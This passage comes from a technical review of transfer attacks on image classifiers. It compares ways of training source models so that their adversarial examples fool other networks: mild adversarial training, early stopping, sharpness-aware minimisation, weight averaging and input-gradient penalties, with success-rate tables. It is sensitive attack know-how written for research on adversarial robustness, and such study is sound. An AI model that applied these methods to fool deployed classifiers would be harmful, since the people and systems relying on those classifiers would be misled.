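They then gave the goal and the altered image to a different network and measured the cosine similarity between its representations of the two. If the source and this network rely on the same patterns, the altered image's representation should be similar to the goal's in both. The table gives averages over 9,900 pairs.

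| Target | Standard source | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

The values rise and fall much as the targeted success rates do, and the transformers again peak at larger training budgets. Attacks from a standard source could often make VGG-16 predict the chosen class without bringing its representation very close to the goal's. Springer and colleagues concluded that standard networks share only a few highly vulnerable features, while a slightly robust network shares many features with every target they tested.

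The figures can be compared within a row but not between rows, because networks differ in how similarly they represent any two images. CLIP, for example, has a high value in the first column even though the standard source rarely fooled it.

The test also does not show why the slightly robust source does better. The attacker finds the altered image by following the source's gradients, just as in an ordinary attack. A smoother source could therefore score higher because its gradients are more reliable, even if it shares no more features with the target.

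On CIFAR-10, the transformers did not need a larger training budget in this test. ViT's similarity rose from 0.269 to a peak of 0.375 at a budget of 0.03, then fell to 0.134 at a budget of 1. CLIP's similarity also peaked at 0.03, and VGG-16's at 0.03 to 0.05. The transformer architecture alone therefore does not explain the preference for a larger budget, which may depend on the dataset or on how the targets learned the task.

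### Why transfer rises and then falls

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment and measured smoothness and gradient similarity as well as transfer. Their source models were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with seven $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.01 to 1, and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with seven budgets from 0.05 to 5. On both datasets, transfer rose and then fell as the budget increased.

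They attribute the curve to changes in smoothness and gradient similarity. Smoothness improves rapidly at small training budgets, then levels off because the model is already very smooth, while gradient similarity declines gradually throughout. A small budget therefore makes the source much smoother with little loss of similarity, but raising it further reduces similarity while adding little smoothness. The ResNet-18 trained at 0.01 lost very little similarity, with a mean gradient cosine of 0.139 with a standard VGG-16, compared with 0.141 for a standard source.

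Adversarial training improves smoothness because of how its loss works. For a single image, the loss it minimises is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The bracket is the most that the loss can rise within the training budget $\epsilon$. A second-order expansion gives

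$$\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)\approx \delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

where $H$ is the source's matrix of second derivatives. Zhang and colleagues assume that the image sits at a local minimum of the loss, so the gradient term is zero. The worst change then points in the direction of greatest curvature. If $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, the bracket becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma\epsilon^2$$

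Adversarial training therefore penalises curvature, and doubling the training budget makes the penalty four times as strong.

The assumption cannot hold exactly. At a local minimum the input gradient is zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow and gradient similarity would be undefined. Without the assumption, the bracket is at most

$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2+\tfrac12\,\sigma\epsilon^2$$

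and at very small budgets the first term dominates. If the gradient has length 1 and $\sigma$ is 20, the two terms are equal at a budget of 0.1, but at 0.01 the gradient term is ten times larger. Very mild adversarial training is therefore mainly a penalty on the length of the gradient.

A shorter gradient usually goes with lower curvature, so the conclusion still holds. In a two-class linear model with weights $w$ that gives the correct class probability $p$, the gradient has length $(1-p)\|w\|_2$ and the curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue, is $p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$. Halving the weights while holding $p$ fixed halves the gradient and quarters the curvature. Deep networks are not linear, but Zhang and colleagues measured the eigenvalue directly and found that adversarial training consistently lowered it.

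If smoothness causes the gain, slightly robust sources should help more when the attack moves further from the original image. The table compares transfer to VGG-16 from Zhang and colleagues' standard and adversarially trained sources. Each cell gives the standard source's transfer rate first, then the adversarially trained source's.

| Attack budget ($\ell_\infty$) | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | ImageNette, untargeted | ImageNette, targeted |
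|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 42.3%, 50.3% | 12.7%, 18.6% | 11.2%, 14.7% | 2.1%, 2.1% |
| 8/255 | 71.4%, 82.7% | 32.7%, 52.4% | 28.7%, 52.1% | 10.4%, 22.5% |
| 16/255 | 90.6%, 95.8% | 53.5%, 74.6% | 61.7%, 96.5% | 33.6%, 84.7% |

The targeted gain on ImageNette grew from nothing at a budget of 4/255 to 51 points at 16/255. Gains in the other columns also grew with the budget, except for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, where the standard source already succeeded on 90.6% of images at the largest budget. With DenseNet-121 as the target on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained source had an untargeted success rate of 65.3% at 4/255, below the standard source's 70.7%. DenseNet-121 was also the convolutional target for which adversarial training improved transfer least in the ImageNet experiments at a training budget of 0.1.

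Accuracy does not explain these gains. In one set of CIFAR-10 models, the standard source classified 94.4% of clean test images correctly and the adversarially trained one 94.3%.

Zhang and colleagues found that smoothness and gradient similarity together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in transfer across all the training methods they studied, depending on the dataset, target and attack budget. This supports their general account. But the calculation pools adversarial training with other methods, and a correlation cannot show that the two quantities cause the rise and fall in transfer under adversarial training.

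### What lowers gradient similarity?

Zhang and colleagues propose that gradient similarity falls because adversarial training changes the data. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible pixel patterns, often pictured as a thin, curved surface called a manifold. An adversarial change can push an image off this surface, and a larger training budget makes this easier. The source then learns from a different distribution of images than the target did, so its gradients point in different directions from the target's.

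Zhang and colleagues tested the broader idea that any shift in the training data lowers similarity, using data augmentation, which alters training images or labels. Similarity generally fell, but it fell most under methods that change the labels, whereas adversarial training changes only the images. Masking out part of each image, the one augmentation method that also changes only the images, lowered similarity the least and left it about the same on ImageNette. The study did not include a direct test, which would hold the training budget fixed and compare a source trained on adversarial examples that stay on the manifold with one trained on examples that leave it.

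Another result suggests that smoothing a model affects its gradients in almost the same way whether or not the training images change. A source trained on unaltered images with a penalty on the length of the input gradient had a mean cosine of 0.139 with a standard VGG-16, the same as the source adversarially trained at 0.01. With an adversarially trained VGG-16, the two sources had cosines of 0.174 and 0.178, compared with 0.131 for a standard source. However, almost no similarity had been lost at these mild settings, so they don't show what causes the larger decline under strong adversarial training. If stronger gradient penalties lowered similarity as much as strong adversarial training does, off-manifold images could not be the whole explanation.

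Springer and colleagues offer a different explanation. A model trained with a large budget learns to ignore patterns that an attacker can easily flip, so attacks computed on it don't change those patterns, even though a standard target still relies on some of them. Suppose a target's gradient has a component of 3 along a coarse pattern and 4 along a fine one. The cosine between the source's and target's gradients is 1 if the two gradients are the same, but only 0.6 if the source ignores the fine pattern.

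This example shows that gradient similarity can fall when a model ignores features, so both explanations fit the curve that Zhang and colleagues measured. Adversarial training restricted to the manifold could distinguish them. It should preserve similarity if off-manifold images cause the drop, but if the requirement to be robust is itself the cause, similarity should still fall whenever the model learns to ignore patterns that the target uses.

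The decline in representation similarity at large training budgets fits the second explanation, but it would also occur if a shift in the data had changed what the source learned. The finding that very robust sources work better against robust targets doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, since such pairs have both similar features and similar training data. Springer and colleagues call their own explanation speculation.

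### Later replications and objections

Later work on targeted attacks confirmed the basic effect with an even smaller $\ell_2$ training budget of 0.01. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), attacks from a ResNet-50 trained at this budget transferred better than attacks from a standard ResNet-50 in most cases. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports significantly stronger transfer from both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 when they were trained this way. With the logit loss, its slightly robust ResNet-50 had a targeted success rate of 23.2% against Swin, a vision transformer. The paper's own attack method raised this to 41.6%, so improvements to the source and to the attack can add up.

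Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarially trained sources in general transfer better than standard ones, which seems to contradict the idea that only mild adversarial training helps. Their robust sources reduced standard targets to an average accuracy of 26.58%, compared with 32.88% for standard sources. But a source trained past its best budget can still beat a standard model, as the ImageNet source trained at 1 did on eight of ten targets. Awad and colleagues compared one training budget with none, so their experiment could not show whether transfer peaks at a particular budget. They also used ready-made weights for their standard models, so the two groups may differ in more than adversarial training.

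Another apparent objection comes from *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, which found no clear relationship between a defended source's measured robustness and its transfer rate, with correlations ranging from −0.5 to 0.5. These correlations used only ten models, one from each tenth of the ranking, so even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. A correlation also measures how well a straight line fits, so it can be close to zero when transfer rises and then falls as robustness increases. And because every source in the comparison was a defended model, few if any are likely to have been only slightly robust.

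*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) raises a more serious objection. It argues that an untargeted attack at 16/255 may succeed by damaging the image, without exploiting any weakness that the two models share, and recommends untargeted attacks at 4/255 or targeted attacks at 16/255. The targeted ImageNet results already meet this standard, since general damage to an image would rarely produce one chosen class out of a thousand. The evidence for untargeted attacks is weaker. At 4/255, attacks from Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 source transferred 8 points better than those from the standard source to VGG-16, equally well to Inception v3, and about 5 points worse to DenseNet-121.

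## Experiments with early stopping, flatness and weight averaging

Mild adversarial training makes a source model smoother, but it needs new adversarial examples at every step. Training the source on ordinary images and stopping early takes less compute. Miller and Vosoughi, in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, call a model undertrained if it has had fewer training steps than the version with the lowest loss on held-out images, and has a higher loss on those images. An undertrained model is a worse classifier, but its adversarial examples often transfer better.

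### Attacks from partly trained models

Miller and Vosoughi trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the training images) and saved the weights after each one. They made adversarial examples from every second saved version, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, and tested them on separately trained targets. The table compares the targets' accuracy under attack from the best partly trained ResNet-18 and from the fully trained one. The plain attack is PGD started from the original image.

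| Target | Plain attack, partly trained | Plain attack, fully trained | With momentum, partly trained | With momentum, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2.2% | 22.4% | 2.2% | 15.6% |
| SENet-18 | 2.8% | 24.4% | 2.2% | 16.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.8% | 22.4% | 2.7% | 18.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 5.6% | 35.4% | 5.6% | 26.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.1% | 21.6% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

All five targets had a clean accuracy of 94% to 96%, so differences in starting accuracy hardly affect the comparison. On adversarial examples from the partly trained source, every target scored below 10%, the accuracy expected from random guessing among ten classes.

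Momentum carries part of each attack step's direction into the next, which helps an attack get past local peaks of the source's loss. It helped attacks from the fully trained source a good deal but barely helped those from the partly trained one, so the partly trained source probably has fewer such peaks. Miller and Vosoughi's measurements support this. In four of the five architectures, the curvature of the loss over inputs had a local minimum at the best epoch for transfer. Momentum also helped more when the source's loss was more curved, with an average correlation of 0.86.

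Gradient similarity explains less of the pattern. It rose sharply after epoch 30, when transfer improved, but for many pairs of models it stayed high when transfer later declined. That decline therefore seems to be due more to a loss of smoothness.

For all but one attack, the best epoch was nearly the same for every target. An attacker can therefore choose when to stop training by testing on their own models, without querying the target.

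Early stopping did not help every source model. On ImageNet, adversarial examples from a partly trained DenseNet-121 cut a ResNet-18 target's accuracy to 5.3%, compared with 17.1% for those from the fully trained version. But a partly trained MobileNetV2 was slightly worse than the fully trained one against three of the five targets and less than a percentage point better against the other two. MobileNetV2 was also the only architecture whose curvature did not dip partway through training.

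Early stopping did not help robust sources either. The success rate of attacks between two ResNet-18s, both adversarially trained with a budget of 0.05, did not peak partway through training. A robust source is already smooth, so early stopping may add little. However, these models also had a different learning-rate schedule from the standard ones, and later work suggests that the schedule matters a great deal.

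Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2021), Nitin (2021), and Chaoning Zhang and colleagues (2021) also recommended early stopping. According to *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023), all three explained its benefit by arguing that a network first learns robust features, which other models are likely to share, and later adds brittle non-robust ones. Gubri and colleagues doubt this explanation, partly because early stopping also improved transfer from source models trained on data altered to contain mostly non-robust features.

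### The drop in learning rate

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers often start with a high rate and cut it at fixed times. Miller and Vosoughi divided theirs by ten at epochs 30 and 60. When they varied the starting rate, the best sources came from epochs 30 to 35 or 60 to 65, soon after a cut. When they repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, transfer rose and fell too. The effect was weaker with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight.

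Gubri and colleagues then tested whether the peak in transfer follows the learning-rate drop. They trained ResNet-50 sources on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and measured the attack success rate on ten targets, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and only images that every target classified correctly. With the usual drops at epochs 50 and 100, transfer to each target peaked between epochs 51 and 55. They also trained five sources, each with a single drop at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked just after the drop in every case, though the peak was smaller for the drop at epoch 25 because the model had not finished its initial learning. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without a peak.

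Transfer therefore depends much more on the time since the drop than on the total amount of training. The pattern was similar on ImageNet, except against two vision transformers, where the success rate stayed low and never declined. The source model's accuracy doesn't explain the peak, because its accuracy on clean images kept rising as transfer fell.

Gubri and colleagues connect the peak to sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights are shifted. They measured it with the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. (Smoothness uses second derivatives with respect to the image.) The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures sharpness in the worst direction, and its trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, measures the total over all directions. Both fell abruptly each time the learning rate dropped, just as transfer rose.

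They picture the training loss as a valley. While the learning rate is high, long steps make the weights bounce from side to side. After the learning rate drops, shorter steps let the weights descend, and transfer is best soon afterwards. With further training the loss keeps falling, but sharpness slowly rises as the weights settle into a narrow hole. A test of individual training steps supports the first part of this account. Steps overshot the lowest point along their path more in the five epochs before each drop than in the epochs just after it.

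The timing alone cannot show that flatness improves transfer, because a drop in the learning rate also changes the model's loss, accuracy and learned features. A stronger test is to deliberately make a source model flatter.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by training a model to have low loss throughout a small neighbourhood of its weights. Each training step has four parts.

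1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the current weights $w_t$ on a batch of images.
2. Move the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$\epsilon_t=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|_2}$$

3. Compute a second gradient at the shifted weights $w_t+\epsilon_t$.
4. Return to $w_t$ and take an ordinary training step using the second gradient:

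$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\alpha_t\left(\nabla L(w_t+\epsilon_t)+\lambda w_t\right)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The procedure resembles adversarial training, but it searches for the worst change to the weights instead of the image. It takes two gradient computations per step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

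The distance $\rho$ determines which solutions minimize SAM's objective. In an invented example, a model with a single weight can settle at the bottom of either of two valleys. At a distance $d$ from the bottom, the loss is $20d^2$ in the narrow valley and $0.1+0.5d^2$ in the wide one.

| | Narrow valley | Wide valley |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the bottom | 0 | 0.100 |
| Highest loss within 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.101 |
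| Highest loss within 0.3 | 1.800 | 0.145 |

Ordinary training and SAM with a neighbourhood of 0.05 both favour the narrow valley. With a neighbourhood of 0.3, SAM favours the wide valley, even though its minimum loss is higher.

The original SAM paper used a neighbourhood size of 0.05 to improve accuracy on clean images. Gubri and colleagues found that training with much larger neighbourhoods produced better source models. They report the best size for plain SAM as 0.3 in the main text and 0.4 in the appendix.

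They tested seven training methods that reduce sharpness.

- SAM itself.
- Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from the last quarter of training.
- ASAM, which adapts SAM's neighbourhood to the scale of the weights.
- GSAM, which also tries to shrink the gap between the ordinary loss and the loss at the shifted weights.
- AGSAM, which combines ASAM and GSAM.
- WASAM, which combines SAM and SWA.
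- LookSAM, which saves computation by calculating SAM's extra gradient only at every fifth step.

All seven methods produced better source models than ordinary full training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Even with the original neighbourhood size, SAM beat early stopping by 9.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ImageNet. The next table compares slight adversarial training with some of these methods, using large neighbourhoods for SAM and its variants. It shows success rates for ResNet-50 sources, averaged over ten targets, at an attack budget of 4/255.

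| Source training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Cost relative to full SGD (ImageNet, CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGD | 17.8% | 56.1% | 1, 1 |
| Early-stopped SGD | 20.0% | 70.2% | 0.77, 0.36 |
| SWA | 20.8% | 60.3% | 1, 1 |
| LookSAM | 34.9% | 77.5% | 1.23, 1.22 |
| SAM | 48.8% | 85.5% | 2, 2 |
| AGSAM | 53.1% | 85.7% | 2, 2 |
| Slight adversarial training | 49.7% | 62.5% | 4, 8 |

SAM's largest advantage over early stopping was 28.8 points, on ImageNet. The comparison was fair to early stopping because Gubri and colleagues chose the stopping epoch by testing every epoch on a separate set of target models. Early stopping gained 14 points over full training on CIFAR-10 but only 2 on ImageNet.

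Better accuracy cannot explain SAM's advantage, because the ImageNet source trained with the large neighbourhood classified 74.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.7% for ordinary training. Regularisation also does not improve transfer in general. For ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 sources, the best weight decay was the one used to train the targets, and stronger weight decay lowered transfer. Demontis and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial examples from their small digit and malware networks transferred better when the networks were trained with strong weight decay than with none.

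Success rates also differ widely between targets, which the averages don't show. SAM raised the ImageNet source's success rate against ResNet-152 from 25.2% to 70.3%, but only from 1.8% to 4.0% against the transformer ViT-B/16. Slight adversarial training reached 62.5% and 17.4% against the same two targets. SAM did better against the four ResNet-type targets and VGG-19, while slight adversarial training did better against the other five. An attacker who expects a target very different from a ResNet should therefore not choose between the two methods on average success alone.

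Zhang and colleagues also found that SAM improved transfer. On CIFAR-10, it helped even against DenseNet-121 at a budget of 4/255, where mild adversarial training had made untargeted attacks less successful. The SAM source's success rate was 88.5%, about 18 points higher than the standard source's. SAM's benefit therefore does not depend on large attack budgets, at which damage to the image could explain the success. On ImageNette, at 8/255, SAM raised targeted success against VGG-16 from 10.4% to 28.1%.

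### Collecting and averaging weights

SAM has to be part of the source's training, whereas *LGV* ("large geometric vicinity"; Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) starts from a model that is already trained. The attacker trains an ordinary ResNet-50 for ten more epochs at a constant, high learning rate, which pushes the weights out of the loss minimum where they had settled. Saving the weights four times per epoch gives 40 models. The attack then uses the gradient of a different saved model at each step, so it takes no more computation than attacking a single model.

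A variant called LGV-SWA averages the 40 sets of weights into one model. The table gives success rates on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255 and, for comparison, includes an attack that adds fresh random noise to the original model's weights at each step.

| Source | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 17.5% | 16.6% | 5.3% |
| Original model with weight noise | 60.6% | 22.9% | 22.7% | 6.6% |
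| LGV-SWA | 84.9% | 44.2% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| LGV | 95.4% | 69.3% | 67.8% | 25.3% |

Adversarial examples from the averaged model transferred much better than those from the original, although the averaged model had lower clean accuracy (72.2% compared with 76.1%). Its loss was also far flatter in weight space, with a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 30, compared with 558 for the original.

Gubri and colleagues suggest that flatness helps because the source's and target's losses have similar shapes but are slightly shifted relative to each other. An adversarial example at a narrow peak of the source's loss may then miss the corresponding peak of the target's, whereas one at a wide peak still has a high loss on the target. For example, if the loss at a distance $d$ from a peak is $5-16d^2$ for a narrow peak and $5-2d^2$ for a wide one, and the target's peak is 0.5 away from the source's, then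 the target's loss is 1 in the narrow case and 4.5 in the wide one. In plots of the losses, LGV's examples lay on wide peaks, and the loss of a ResNet-50 target looked like a shifted copy of LGV's.

Averaging could also help without any appeal to flatness. Let $\bar w$ be the average of $K$ collected sets of weights $w_k$. If these are close together, the input gradient of each model is approximately

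$$\nabla_x L(x;w_k)\approx\nabla_x L(x;\bar w)+J\,(w_k-\bar w)$$

where $J$ describes how the input gradient changes with the weights. The deviations $w_k-\bar w$ sum to zero, so averaging over the models gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L(x;w_k)\approx\nabla_x L(x;\bar w)$$

Attacking the averaged model is therefore nearly the same as attacking all 40 at once. Individual models' quirks tend to cancel out, leaving more of what the models have in common.

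A wide collection of models is not enough to improve transfer. Zhang and colleagues found that LGV made a source trained with SAM transfer worse on CIFAR-10. Collecting weights with plain SGD lowered the source's untargeted success rate against VGG-16 from 65.0% to 57.2%, at a budget of 4/255, while collecting them with SAM raised it to 69.5%. They conclude that SAM had found a region of weights that transfers well and that SGD at a high learning rate moved the weights out of it.

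This harm does not always occur. In Gubri and colleagues' 2023 results on ImageNet, LGV with plain SGD raised the average success rate of a large-neighbourhood SAM source from 48.8% to 54.7% at the same budget. But LGV reached 53.5% from an ordinary source, so most of the advantage of starting with SAM was gone. This fits the idea that SGD moves the weights out of the region SAM had found. Whether the move helps or hurts probably depends on how good the collected models are compared with the SAM source.

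### Flatness as a cause of transfer

The best evidence that flatness improves transfer comes from SAM, because it trains the source model specifically for flatness and transfer improves. Transfer improves further when SAM uses a larger neighbourhood. Flatness could also be something that several kinds of good source model have in common, since adversarially trained models tend to be flatter than standard ones.

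The LGV models are evidence that flatness alone does not make a model a better source. The 40 individual collected models were considerably flatter than the original, with an average largest eigenvalue of 168 compared with 558. Yet Gubri and colleagues found that the original was generally a better source than the individual models. This may be because a high learning rate leaves each collected model partway up the side of the valley, where it fits the data less well. If so, averaging the weights would help by bringing them nearer the centre of the valley as well as by making the model flatter.

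The directions in which the collected models differ also matter. Gubri and colleagues added either random noise or the differences between models collected in a separate LGV run to the weights of LGV-SWA. Adding the differences gave better transfer, by 8.6 points on average. Both versions were centred on the same flat model, so its flatness cannot account for the gap.

SAM may also improve transfer by changing properties other than flatness, such as gradient similarity and smoothness. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, it raised the mean cosine similarity between the source's gradients and those of a standard VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.196. By the first-order formula, this would increase a small transferred attack's effect on the target's loss by 39%. SAM also made the source smoother, though penalizing input gradients directly smoothed it more.

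Another penalty meant to find flat solutions, which reduces the norm of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, raised the cosine only to 0.153. On ImageNette, at 8/255, it gave an untargeted success rate of 33.3% against VGG-16, compared with 28.7% for standard training and 58.7% for SAM. The gap between this penalty and SAM could mean that flatness is not all that matters for transfer, or the penalty may have flattened the source less than SAM did. Comparing the two at equal sharpness and equal accuracy would help to separate these explanations.

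Mathematically, flatness is also only indirectly related to transfer. Sharpness depends on second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, but an attacker follows the gradient with respect to the image. How much that gradient changes when the weights change depends on mixed derivatives, the matrix $J$ above, which can be large even when the weight-space curvature is small. Flatness can affect transfer only through the source's input gradients, and no result described here proves that a flatter model must have more transferable ones. Most likely, training for flatness, especially with SAM, reliably gives better input gradients, but a low sharpness score by itself is a poor way to choose a source.

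Two papers study flatness around the adversarial example, which depends on the attack as well as the model. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives theory and experiments showing that flatter examples transfer better, provided the difference between source and target is kept under control. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) argues that an example can appear flat and still be overfitted to the source. It considers both the loss values around the example and how the gradient changes there.

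Flatness in the weights and flatness around the example seem to contribute separately. Gubri and colleagues combined SAM with RAP, an attack that searches for examples in flat regions. On ImageNet, at 4/255, RAP raised the average success rate from 17.8% to 26.2% with the ordinary source and from 48.8% to 56.2% with the SAM source. The gains were similar, at 8.4 and 7.4 points.

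## Experiments with gradient penalties, augmentation and other training choices

SAM affects a source model's input gradients only indirectly, through the model's weights. Developers can instead penalise the gradients directly in the training loss. Other routine training choices, such as how to augment the images or whether to normalise the network's layers, change the input gradients as a side effect.

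### Penalties on the gradient and the Jacobian

The input-gradient penalty adds the length of the loss's input gradient to the ordinary training loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{grad}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell(f(x_i),y_i)\|_2\Big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of logits, one for each class, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty flattens the loss for the correct label around each training image. The input-Jacobian penalty flattens the logits themselves:

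$$L_{\mathrm{Jac}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|_F\Big]$$

The Jacobian $\nabla_x f$ has one row per class and one column per pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which that class's logit changes with that pixel value. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

If $J$ is the Jacobian, $p$ the list of predicted probabilities and $y$ a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the loss's gradient is

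$$\nabla_x \ell = J^{\top}(p-y)$$

A small Jacobian therefore guarantees a small loss gradient. But the loss gradient can also be small when the Jacobian is large, because $p-y$ is close to zero when the network is confident and right. With two classes, the loss gradient's length is $(1-p)$ times the length of the gradient of the difference between the two logits, where $p$ is now the probability of the correct class. If the logit difference has a gradient of length 20, the loss gradient has length 0.2 at 99% confidence and 8 at 60%. A confident network can thus have a low gradient penalty on its training images even though its logits still change sharply with the input.

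Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed a gradient penalty in 1992 to help networks generalise. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tried a squared version of it as a defence, using small convolutional networks for digits and letters. The penalised networks resisted fast-gradient-sign examples made on other networks. But examples made on the penalised networks fooled all the other networks about equally well. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested that the penalty might also help an attacker.

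Some adversarial examples made on networks trained with gradient penalties may fool other models because the altered image looks like another class. When Ross and Doshi-Velez altered images to make such networks predict a chosen digit, the images often resembled that digit, and people rated the networks' mistakes as more reasonable than those of other networks.

The same experiments included a source trained with defensive distillation, in which a developer trains one network and then trains a second on the first one's output probabilities. On two of the three datasets, the second network's loss gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. The attack therefore left the images unchanged, and they fooled no models. A targeted attack, which uses the loss for a wrong class, produced nonzero gradients, and its examples transferred.

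### Input penalties compared with SAM

Zhang and colleagues trained sources with each penalty, with SAM, and with SAM and a penalty together. They used three random seeds per setting and kept the penalties weak enough for every source to stay above 90% accuracy. The table gives the mean cosine similarity between each source's gradients and those of a standard VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, followed by transfer rates for plain PGD under $\ell_\infty$ budgets. The CIFAR-10 rates are for a ResNet-50 target.

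| Source training | Cosine | CIFAR-10, 4/255, untargeted | CIFAR-10, 16/255, targeted | ImageNette, 8/255, VGG-16, untargeted | ImageNette, 8/255, MobileNetV2, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 54.3% | 55.7% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.139 | 62.3% | 89.9% | 62.5% | 65.2% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 74.2% | 87.3% | 68.5% | 67.6% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 76.1% | 92.3% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
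| SAM and gradient penalty | 0.153 | 64.7% | 99.2% | 72.5% | 78.5% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 83.1% | 98.3% | 76.6% | 73.1% |

At the smallest budget on CIFAR-10, the transfer rates follow the cosines almost exactly. The exception is the gradient penalty, which raised transfer by 8 points without improving the cosine, presumably because it made the source smoother. The difference between SAM and the Jacobian penalty at this budget is too small to resolve with three seeds. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and plain PGD from the combined source also beat the 58.4% that an attack with momentum reached from the standard source.

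Adding the gradient penalty to SAM removed most of SAM's advantage in gradient similarity and lowered transfer by 11 points at 4/255, but it raised transfer by 7 points in the targeted attack at 16/255.

The ranking of SAM and the input penalties reversed between the two datasets. Zhang and colleagues compared them on four targets at three budgets, with targeted and untargeted attacks, for 24 comparisons per dataset. On CIFAR-10, SAM beat the gradient penalty in nearly all of them and the Jacobian penalty in 18. On ImageNette, the Jacobian penalty beat SAM in all 24 and the gradient penalty beat it in 21. The gradient penalty's lead is less certain because its results varied considerably between seeds. Against VGG-16 at 8/255, for example, its error bar was 14.3 points, compared with 2.1 for the Jacobian penalty.

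### Why the smoothest source is not always the best

Both input penalties produced smoother models than SAM did, especially on CIFAR-10, but adversarial examples from the SAM models transferred better on that dataset. This conflicts with a simple reading of Demontis and colleagues' results, in which examples from more strongly regularised source models usually transferred better.

Distance may explain part of the reversal. A change of 8/255 to every pixel value has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 12 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers. An attack on the larger image moves further from its starting point, so a steady source gradient along the way matters more. The few ImageNette comparisons in which SAM matched or beat the gradient penalty were all at 4/255, the shortest distance. The sources' training also differed,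 since Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 sources from scratch but fine-tuned ImageNet classifiers for ImageNette.

The measure of smoothness can mislead too. The largest eigenvalue of the second-derivative matrix measures how much the gradient changes in absolute terms, whereas PGD uses only its signs. Halving a model's loss everywhere halves both the gradient and the eigenvalue, so the model counts as smoother, yet the attack is exactly the same. For a small step of length $r$, the angle through which the gradient turns depends on

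$$\frac{\sigma r}{\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue in magnitude. A penalty that shrinks the curvature and the gradient in the same proportion leaves this ratio unchanged.

### Batch normalisation

Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, used a measure that depends only on direction. They took the cosine between a model's input gradient at an image and its gradient at a slightly altered copy:

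$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y),\,\nabla_x \ell(x+\nu,y)\big)\big]$$

The alteration $\nu$ is usually random noise. A value near 1 means that the gradient hardly turns over short distances.

Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. It speeds up training and usually raises accuracy, so most modern convolutional networks include it. Benz and colleagues found that it lowered the cosine throughout standard training. It also made networks easier to attack directly. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 had 76.54% clean accuracy with batch normalisation and 71.60% without it. Under a PGD attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25, its accuracy was 19.50% with batch normalisation and 28.00% without it. Three other kinds of normalisation also reduced accuracy under attack in nearly every network. Most of the other design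 and optimisation choices they examined had no significant effect on the cosine.

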